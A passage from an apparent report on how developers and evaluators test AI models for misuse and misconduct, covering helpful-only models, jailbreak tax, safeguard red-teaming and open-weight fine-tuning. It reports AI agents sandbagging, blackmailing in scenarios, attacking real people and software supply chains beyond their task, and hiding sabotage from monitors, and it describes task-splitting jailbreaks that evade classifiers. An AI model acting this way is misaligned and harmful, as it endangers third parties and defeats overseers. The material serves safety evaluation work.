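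Some of them showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. One of the Qwen models suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users who hadn't asked for them, and its answers included a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such answers much more rarely, and they mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist people better.

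Other changes were less dramatic. Most of the models went along with users who described delusions. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. Two answered harmful requests but called their answers inappropriate if the user asked about them, which suggests that the training had changed their behavior but not much else.

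The team then trained its own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Many of the same problems appeared, and misalignment generally increased during training. As a control, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning stage with the same amount of harmless data, and the models neither became compliant nor showed egregious misalignment. The content of the examples therefore seems to be the cause, rather than fine-tuning itself.

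Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives a more reassuring view of emergent misalignment in general. They repeated the original experiment, which trained models to write insecure code, and reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently. It also tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned the task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. In a second set of experiments, which used medical data, stopping early kept models from becoming generally untruthful in 67 percent of cases.

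Neither experiment trained models to comply with harmful requests, so the figures may not carry over to helpful-only models. Stopping training early might also conflict with the refusal check if the model is still refusing at that point. Larger models were more susceptible, which is a concern when testing the largest ones.

The team reduced most of these side effects by also training the model on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character. The resulting models complied with harmful requests but showed less misalignment and regret, and they were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. They still tended to validate delusions.

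One side effect that matters for upper bounds is more frequent "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on a test. The team gave models simple arithmetic along with information implying that a high score would interfere with an assigned goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. In its written reasoning, the ordinary model often identified the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only model put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Some of the versions with the trained character also sandbagged, occasionally without any assigned goal. A dangerous-capability test wouldn't normally give the model a reason to do badly, but evaluators who assume that a fully compliant model must be trying its best could be mistaken.

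For a misuse test, most of the other changes hardly matter. If a helpful-only model gives a correct answer about a pathogen and then says it wants to dominate the world, the answer still counts as evidence of what the model can do. The changes matter much more when evaluators want to measure the model's own conduct.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some risks don't require a person who wants to cause harm. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a long task using tools such as a command line, might break into a computer that nobody asked it to attack, or mislead its operator about what it has done. To assess these risks, evaluators need to know both what the model can do when somebody tries to get it to (its capability) and what it tends to do in a given situation without anybody asking for the harm (its disposition, which many papers call a propensity).

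The argument for testing models with their safeguards removed applies to misuse, where a tester who removes too many errs on the side of caution. It doesn't apply to a model's own dispositions, because there the tester needs to know how often the deployed version misbehaves in the situations it encounters. A model retrained to comply is a different model, and it could behave worse or better than the deployed one.

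A helpful-only model could behave worse than the product because of emergent misalignment, or because it has lost some reluctance to hack. It could behave better if it pays more attention to an operator who says which computers are off limits. In the sandbagging tests, Opus 4.5 sandbagged more after helpful-only training, while the other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. So a helpful-only model's rate of misbehavior is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the product's rate.

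Switching off external classifiers doesn't have this problem, because the model keeps whatever refusals and tendencies it had. Leaving them on could spoil the test, because they might interrupt an attack at its first suspicious step, before anyone could see where it was heading. But a test without classifiers doesn't perfectly match the product, because it can't show whether an agent that runs into a block would give up or look for a way around it.

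Helpful-only models are still useful for assessing these risks, because misconduct takes ability as well as inclination. If a model can't sabotage a project undetected even when ordered to, it can't do so of its own accord either. Evaluators who want to show that a model lacks this ability should first remove its refusals. If they want to argue instead that the model is able but wouldn't, they have to test the version that the developer will deploy.

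### The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for these tests but did not change the models themselves. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. When the system prompt encouraged it, they would help simulated users plan attacks or shop for nuclear materials, often after a simple direct request. In another test, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 percent of samples and o4-mini in 1 percent when a fictional scenario gave them a motive and an opportunity.

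Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 4 as the tester, to play the users and invent the situations in thousands of conversations. An ordinary model might well have refused to play somebody planning an attack. It didn't matter whether helpful-only training had changed the tester's own tendencies, because nobody was measuring them.

Neither company treats the percentages as estimates of how often these behaviours occur in use. The average scores depended on 250 starting scenarios that Bowman and colleagues call "fairly arbitrary", and Anthropic had to modify the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their rates aren't comparable with those of the other models. Bowman and colleagues recommend reading such results as existence proofs, which show that a model will do something under certain prompts. OpenAI (2025) likewise aimed to find what kinds of concerning behaviour the models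 might attempt, and warned against taking the results as representative of the real world. A single case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anybody, but finding no cases doesn't set an upper bound on how often it would, because the next scenario might produce one.

Anthropic also tested agents' ability to complete a harmless task and a harmful one at the same time without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns and probably hampered o3 and o4-mini in particular. An OpenAI model's low score therefore isn't an upper bound on its ability to commit sabotage, since it would probably have scored higher with suitable software.

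### UK AISI's tests with the filters off

UK AISI switches off developers' cyber classifiers when it tests how well models can hack. The institute has described a July 2026 test in which it compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) by running seven models on them 122 times in total. According to OpenAI, the institute also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they weren't, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

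Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent took action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) puts the total at 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to manipulate the people who maintain software there.

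The software developer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. Those choices explain how the actions reached real people, but not why the agents tried them, and the other five models in the exercise accounted for none of the 19. Dividing 10 by 122 gives about 8 percent, but that figure mixes models that behaved very differently, so it isn't a useful estimate for any of them.

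In September 2026 the institute published a more controlled test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on. UK AISI reports that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test took place before Astra's release, with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulation that touched no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

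A completed attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the difference might be that Astra is better at hacking. The institute also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity, such as using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, at a higher rate than the older models. This makes it less likely that skill explains the whole difference, though it could still explain the difference in activities that are hard to carry out.

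Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which made the permitted routes seem not to work. The rate could therefore be much lower on ordinary tasks. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

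Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, which the institute calls the main limitation of its results. This could bias the rate in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects somebody is watching, or worse because it concludes that no real person will suffer.

OpenAI's own tests point the other way. The company says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace settings. In another of its tests, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. (Socket sells security software,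 so it has some interest in alarming its readers, but these figures favour OpenAI.)

These results can all be true because a disposition shows only in particular situations. Astra might stay within its limits on most work but break them more often than Sol when the permitted routes have failed. Neither OpenAI's zero nor the institute's 29.2 percent is an upper bound on Astra's misconduct, since a different scenario could produce a higher rate. The 29.2 percent is a reasonable upper estimate only of how often the public version, with its classifiers on, would complete the same attack in the same simulated situation. This assumes that being blocked wouldn't make the model try harder.

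When the institute tests a model's ability with the filters off, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against intruders. This time the agents were told to break in, so the test did not measure what they would do unasked. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute stressed that these were minimum capabilities, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results.

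It is a lower bound for that network only. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. Another company might fare better than Zero Energy did if it has a competent security team, or worse if it has neglected its updates.

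## Guarded services: test the defences or remove them?

UK AISI ran two exercises on GPT-5.5 and cyberattacks. One measured what the model could do, though the institute cautioned that the results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the other, a red team (testers who act as attackers) tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access to a guarded service could reasonably base its risk assessment on either kind of test.

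### Two arguments

The argument for attacking the product as customers meet it goes like this:

1. Attackers can use the model only through the developer's service.
2. Any harmful help they get must therefore come past the safeguards.
3. Skilled testers who attack the service will get at least as much out of it as the attackers will.
4. So the testers' best result shows the most that attackers can get.

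Unless the model is stolen, the first two steps correctly describe an ordinary user's position. The third is a guess about what other people will manage later. Attackers may have more time or better jailbreaks than the testers did, so the result is only a lower bound on the risk.

Developers can make step 3 more believable by testing harder. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Few attackers have that much computing power, but an automatic search mostly explores the kinds of attack its designers thought of, and an attacker with a different idea doesn't need as much.

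The opposing argument starts from this weakness:

1. Testers cannot count on finding every jailbreak that attackers will find.
2. A jailbreak makes a model comply, but it doesn't teach the model anything.
3. A helpful-only model complies already.
4. So a helpful-only model, with good prompts and tools, will score at least as high as the jailbroken product.

This gives an upper bound, as long as the helpful-only model is undamaged and the testers elicit its capabilities well. The bound is loose, though, because it assumes that attackers get past every safeguard immediately, undetected, and without effort or expense.

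The guarded service in the earlier invented example passed because its helpful-only score of 55 was below the danger line of 60. If the line were at 50, neither that score nor the 35 from jailbreaking would be enough to decide whether the service passes, because the true figure for attackers could be above or below 50.

### Helpful-only o3 as a stand-in

OpenAI relied on the second argument when it assessed its open-weight gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI offered only as a service. For the biology tests they used a helpful-only o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for an attacker who jailbreaks the guarded o3, or who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. The proxy should cover both, since a model that will do the whole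 task can also answer the parts and combine them.

Whether an overestimate of o3 is cautious depends on what the comparison is for. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological capability. If a retrained gpt-oss scores below o3, it should be below the threshold too, and a helpful-only o3 is the right version to use because refusals would only muddy its score. OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already get. For that purpose, an overestimate of o3 is the wrong way to err. Attackers had access to the guarded o3, and if they could get much less from it than the helpful-only score suggests, then gpt-oss would add more than the comparison shows. (Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, which avoids this problem.)

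For the cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7 percent of the time. Even if every refused attempt would otherwise have succeeded, its average success rate per attempt would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. Such a small correction would hardly justify making a helpful-only version, and the extra training can itself damage the model.

The 0.7 percent figure applies only to those tests, which used hacking puzzles from public competitions and small simulated networks. It is weak evidence of how o3 would respond to someone who wanted help attacking a hospital. Testers could not use the public version of Astra in the same way, because it refuses advanced cybersecurity work. Evaluators who want to use a production model in place of a helpful-only one need to count its refusals on each test.

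### How good a jailbroken answer is

If jailbreaking makes a model's answers much worse, the helpful-only score could be far above anything an attacker will get. Measuring this is difficult because few people can mark a set of weapon instructions, and fewer should. *The Jailbreak Tax* got round the problem by making models refuse harmless questions. The researchers trained or instructed Llama models to turn down mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers against a key. They defined the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered:

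jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

A model that falls from 90 percent to 72 percent pays a tax of 20 percent.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing refusals. They rewrote school arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs and, as a control, rewrote the same problems to be about things like unicorns. Haiku lost up to 26 percent of its accuracy when jailbroken, while the losses on the Llama models ranged from almost nothing to over 90 percent. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals did not predict how much it damaged the answers, and larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

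An attacker can try several jailbreaks and keep the one that gives the best answers, at least if they can recognise a good answer. The working jailbreak that degrades answers least therefore matters more than the average one. If even one jailbreak causes no degradation, the attacker can match the helpful-only model's score.

A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, suggests that the jailbreak tax is also shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten prompt styles and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7 percent. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak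 on all five sets.

This contradicts the earlier finding that the tax is as large for stronger models as for weaker ones. Different attacks and a newer family of models may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker Claude models often couldn't understand a disguised request, while stronger ones could understand it and work on the question.

The classifiers on Anthropic's current product would block most of the 28 jailbreaks. The strongest one got past them on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful requests, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2 percent of its accuracy under it. More evasive versions of this attack did not degrade the answers any more than less evasive ones. Anthropic has no obvious interest in publishing that its own classifiers can be beaten, which makes the result more believable. But the test counted only blocked exchanges, so it leaves out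 the chance that someone would notice a pattern across a whole account.

Some evidence suggests that the tax remains high for longer tasks. In a preliminary test in which a helpful-only Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average. Zhu and colleagues also saw larger losses on questions that need a lot of reasoning than on recall questions, although five sets of questions are too few to be sure of the pattern. They recommend that safety cases not rely on the tax, and that developers test the particular model, jailbreak and task before discounting the risk from jailbroken models.

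The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, comes to a similar view from attacks on real products. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. For question answering, the helpful-only score is therefore fairly close to what a *successful* jailbreaker gets. As an upper bound, it is loose mainly because it leaves out the effort needed to jailbreak the system.

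### A guarded model and an unguarded one

An attacker can use more than one model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has a strong model with safeguards and a weak one without them. The weak model complies with any request but can't do the hard parts of a harmful task. The weak model divides the task into harmless-looking questions, sends those to the strong model and combines the answers.

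To test whether this works, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that strong, compliant models gave the same answer to, that Claude models refused and that weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions. The attacker's gain, or uplift, is the share of questions answered correctly with the attack minus the share the weak model answered correctly alone, which was close to chance.

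The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The last two columns show results for the best of four jailbreaks and the better of two splitting methods.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
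| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

GPT-5 shows the problem with testing only the production system. It refused nearly all of the testers' direct requests and resisted jailbreaks better than any other model tested. A red team that tried only those two methods would have reported that attackers could get fewer than a fifth of the answers, but splitting the task got half of them. On Gemini, jailbreaks worked better than splitting, so a red team that tried only splitting would also have reported too low a number.

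These results don't directly test OpenAI's proxy, because Brown and colleagues had no helpful-only o3. They also chose the questions so that compliant strong models would agree on the answers, and used that agreement as the answer key. A compliant model was therefore almost bound to come out ahead of the attackers on this benchmark. (If the compliant models shared a mistake, the key has it too.)

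The proxy could fail if the weak model can supply information that the strong one can't. For example, a developer might have filtered certain virology papers out of the strong model's training data, and an attacker could fill the gap with an open-weight model trained on them. Together, the two might outscore the helpful-only strong model alone. Testers could cover this case by giving the helpful-only model access to the best open-weight models available, which would take little extra effort.

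Splitting a task also makes the attack harder to notice. Brown and colleagues found that the separate questions looked much more like ordinary biology questions than jailbreaks did, so filters that judge one message at a time worked poorly against them. Defences that track a user's requests over time showed more promise. This is a reason to test monitoring separately from the filters, since a score for blocked messages doesn't measure how well monitoring works.

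### How long it takes to break in

If jailbroken answers are nearly as good as unguarded ones, safeguards help mainly by making those answers slow, difficult and risky to get. The UK AI Security Institute measures part of this by timing its own experts. In a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, and over 7 hours to develop a new one for the second. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well.

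The most recent figure is six hours, for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute needed that long to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents. (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same figure for hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.) OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The drop from seven hours for biology in 2025 to six for cyberattacks in 2026 doesn't show that safeguards are getting worse, because developers have put more work into defending biology.

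Safeguards vary widely in strength, even among models of the same age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, jailbreaking the latest models takes between about 30 minutes and about five hours, depending on the provider. For some other kinds of harmful request, it takes only about 10 minutes. A single jailbreak time for a whole product could be misleading. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. In a public competition that the institute helped to analyse, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, so developers can't infer the strength of their safeguards from a capability score.

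The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Its testers may also have more help than attackers do. When UK AISI tested biosecurity defences for OpenAI, the company supplied helpful-only variants and prototypes of the safeguards, and switched off some of the mitigations so that the team could examine parts of the system separately. An outsider would have to work out how those parts behave by using the product.

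But only one person has to invent a universal jailbreak. If that person publishes it, later attackers can use it in minutes, at least until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every attacker needs the seven hours it took to invent the attack.

### From hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine the two kinds of test. In its example, capability tests on a helpful-only version have confirmed that the model is dangerous without safeguards. The developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the added risk below some threshold, since it can't argue that the model is unable to help.

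The attackers in this example are novices who work alone and have less than $30,000 each. The developer first estimates how many would cause serious harm without the AI model, given how long the work takes and how long such people are willing to work on it. Next it estimates how much faster the work would go with the unguarded model. Then a red team tries to get a set of representative harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer adds the time this takes to the attacker's schedule.

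The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that everyone who persists to the end succeeds, and that in a given year 10 people would persist for at least 10 weeks, 3 of them for at least 25 weeks and 1 for at least 40.

| Situation | Weeks needed | People who succeed | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 40 | 1 | |
| Model without safeguards | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Model with safeguards that cost 15 weeks | 25 | 3 | 2 |

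If the developer's limit is 3 added successes a year, the unguarded model fails and the guarded one passes. A published jailbreak that cut the 15 weeks to zero would bring added successes back to 9 a year.

In this method, the developer also uses the helpful-only model to grade the red team's answers. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it is as useful as the helpful-only model's answer. The score accounts for any jailbreak tax, because a garbled answer gets less credit. Developers therefore need a helpful-only model even to test their defences properly.

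Account bans need separate treatment because testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks if the developer kept banning them. For the main test, Clymer and colleagues propose instead telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding time to their score. A different team would measure how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

Adding time for a ban seems reasonable, but it doesn't fit every kind of detection. The safeguards in the example include reports to the police in the worst cases, and an arrest would end the attempt rather than delay it. The fear of arrest may also deter some people from trying. A developer that counts only the lost time would therefore underestimate how much these safeguards help. If attackers split their work into smaller tasks that its monitoring rarely notices, it would instead overestimate the help.

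Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps red-teaming its safeguards after release, follows new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within about a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder. The developer must also estimate the harm that could follow within that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In the invented example, 9 added successes a year comes to 0.75 in a month of full exposure. The helpful-only score is suited to this estimate, although it is too loose to forecast harm for the whole year.

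One weak input is the estimate of how long would-be attackers persist, which comes largely from experts' judgement. Small changes to it could reverse the verdict. If 6 people rather than 3 were willing to spend 25 weeks, the guarded model would add 5 successes and fail. The example also covers only novices following a single path to harm. A criminal group or a government could hire people as good as the red team, so the developer would need a different argument for those attackers. When an attacker is skilled and well funded, it may be safest to assume that the safeguards will fail and use the helpful-only score.

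### One model with several levels of safeguards

Some developers offer the same model at several levels of protection, so one model can have more than one production system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and OpenAI gives selected users looser cyber limits on Astra. One helpful-only test covers all the levels because the underlying model is the same, but the developer has to repeat the safeguard tests at each level.

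The level of safeguards may also change during a test. A red teamer who spends hours sending harmful requests from one account might trigger the stricter refusals that OpenAI can apply to flagged users of Astra. They would then be testing a better-guarded model than an attacker with a new account would face. Red teams should therefore use fresh accounts or record which level they faced. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests on Astra avoid part of this problem by leaving out the production classifiers, so they measure only how well the model itself resists jailbreaks. OpenAI says its other safeguards make a successful jailbreak much harder.

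Trusted users are at the other end. Somebody who steals a security researcher's login, or persuades a colleague to share one, faces the safeguards that apply to the researcher. If those safeguards allow the model to write working exploits, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, and the hours it takes to break the public version are irrelevant. For this attacker, testers should start with a valid trusted account and see what the service will do. The helpful-only score is still the upper bound, because trusted accounts still have some limits. For example, a researcher with looser cyber limits may face the ordinary biology filters, so the stolen account would not help with a pathogen.

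The chance of such a theft depends on the number of accounts as well as on how carefully the developer vets each user. With 1,000 trusted accounts, each with an independent 1-in-500 chance of compromise in a year, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is about 86 percent. Those figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't assume that a large trusted-access programme contains no attackers. The separate team that Clymer and colleagues assign to identity checks could also test how hard it is to obtain or take over a trusted account. Some methods are illegal to try, so experts would have to estimate how difficult they are. Monitoring for sudden changes in an account's behaviour would help, though an attacker who wants the same kind of exploit as the account's owner might not stand out.

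OpenAI has a reasonable case for giving defenders more access. When it released GPT-5.6, it said its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access would favour defenders. That argument applies less easily to Astra, which OpenAI says can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker with a trusted Astra account could do far more damage than one with a trusted GPT-5.6 account, so OpenAI should test and protect Astra accounts more rigorously.

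## Open weights: testing the model an attacker could train

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted service. Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Such oversight is much harder when people run a model on their own hardware, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn businesses in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

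The release is also irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses, because people can modify and share the weights without the developer being able to see or influence what they do. The weights still contain the refusal training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. This is only mildly reassuring, because one skilled person can remove them for everyone else. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so many attackers won't need to remove the refusal training themselves.

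The refusal rate of the released version is therefore poor evidence about misuse. It measures how the model behaves when nobody has modified it, which is useful to a company building a homework helper. But Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, used refusal rates to estimate possible harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the range of versions that other people could make from a release, and treats ordinary prompt-and-answer tests as a lower bound on the worst case.

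### The attacker in the gpt-oss study

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether it could reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model is at this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The team left out a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

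The imagined attacker is technically skilled, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist training data, and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. However, this attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. (Anybody who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.)

Expertise seems to matter more than money in drawing that line. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, though it excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

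The malicious fine-tuning had two parts. In the first, the team trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 percent, and it still answered difficult science questions as well as before. It therefore passed both checks required of a helpful-only model.

In the second part, the team trained the model in each dangerous field. For biology, they used specialist material and taught the model to search the web more effectively, because browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier tests. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. It had a command line and a web browser, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

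OpenAI used its internal training methods throughout. Most attackers don't have anything as good, so the test is stricter than if an outsider had run it with public tools.

### What the training changed

The table compares the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and human experts. Its results come from the paper and the model card, which report on slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so small differences between the two sources don't mean much.

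| Test | What it covers | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Below | Above a baseline of about 20 percent |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point above | Above a strong expert's 63 percent, below the experts' consensus of 80 percent |
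| ProtocolQA | Explaining what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | Below | Below a baseline of 54 percent |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same for procedures that are not online | Below | Below a strong expert's 36.4 percent |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Hacking puzzles | Three points below | No baseline |
| Five cyber ranges | Attacks on simulated networks from start to finish | Both at 0 percent without hints | No baseline, but a professional should solve all five |

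The released model scored 0 on Gryphon, the only biology test with direct questions about weapons, because it refused every question. As the malicious fine-tuning went on, the score rose above the expert baseline. A tester who used only the released model would have recorded no ability on this test.

The other three biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the released model rarely refused them. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model still scored below the experts, even though the team had added training material aimed at this weakness. The team also had several copies of the model vote on the multiple-choice questions, which didn't help.

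SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, another open-weight model, when R1 could also browse. In the model card's summary of SecureBio's work, however, gpt-oss remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. That summary also covers tasks for agents and attacks by human testers, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

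In cybersecurity, the retrained model did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. No model completed a cyber range without hints. The paper and the card differ on the runs with hints, in which the testers supplied a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues limit the 0 percent success rate to runs without hints, while OpenAI writes in the card that no model solved any of the five ranges even with them.

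OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

### Why refusals mattered in biology and hardly in hacking

Removing refusals can only recover answers that a model was withholding. On the Gryphon questions, gpt-oss was withholding all of its answers. It never refused on the hacking tests, so there were no withheld answers to recover there.

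Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the other improvement in biology to the browsing tool. Browsing helped little with the hacking puzzles. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent. The difference makes sense if the biology tests mostly require knowledge, which a model can often look up, while the puzzles require skill in carrying out a long task. The model failed at the puzzles because it misjudged time limits, used its tools clumsily, and gave up too early on approaches that were working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in general skills of this kind, so training on 264 more puzzles added little.

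The team also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

Letting the model retry was more promising, but Wallace and colleagues estimate from their scores that it would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts unnoticed on a private machine, but someone attacking a company's live network probably could not. The same weights could therefore be more dangerous to open-source code than to live networks.

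As with o3, the low refusal rate applies only to these tests. Capture-the-flag puzzles are commonly done as a hobby and to train defenders, so a model has little reason to refuse them. Anti-refusal fine-tuning might matter much more for openly malicious requests.

### How far the result is an upper bound

OpenAI presents the biology results as a test of the model's upper limit, but the card describes the puzzle scores as likely lower bounds, because better software around the model could raise them substantially. If the attacker is very capable, the study as a whole seems to give a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the maximum. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps; for example, they contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools they gave the model were basic, and they didn't restore the hazardous material that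 OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

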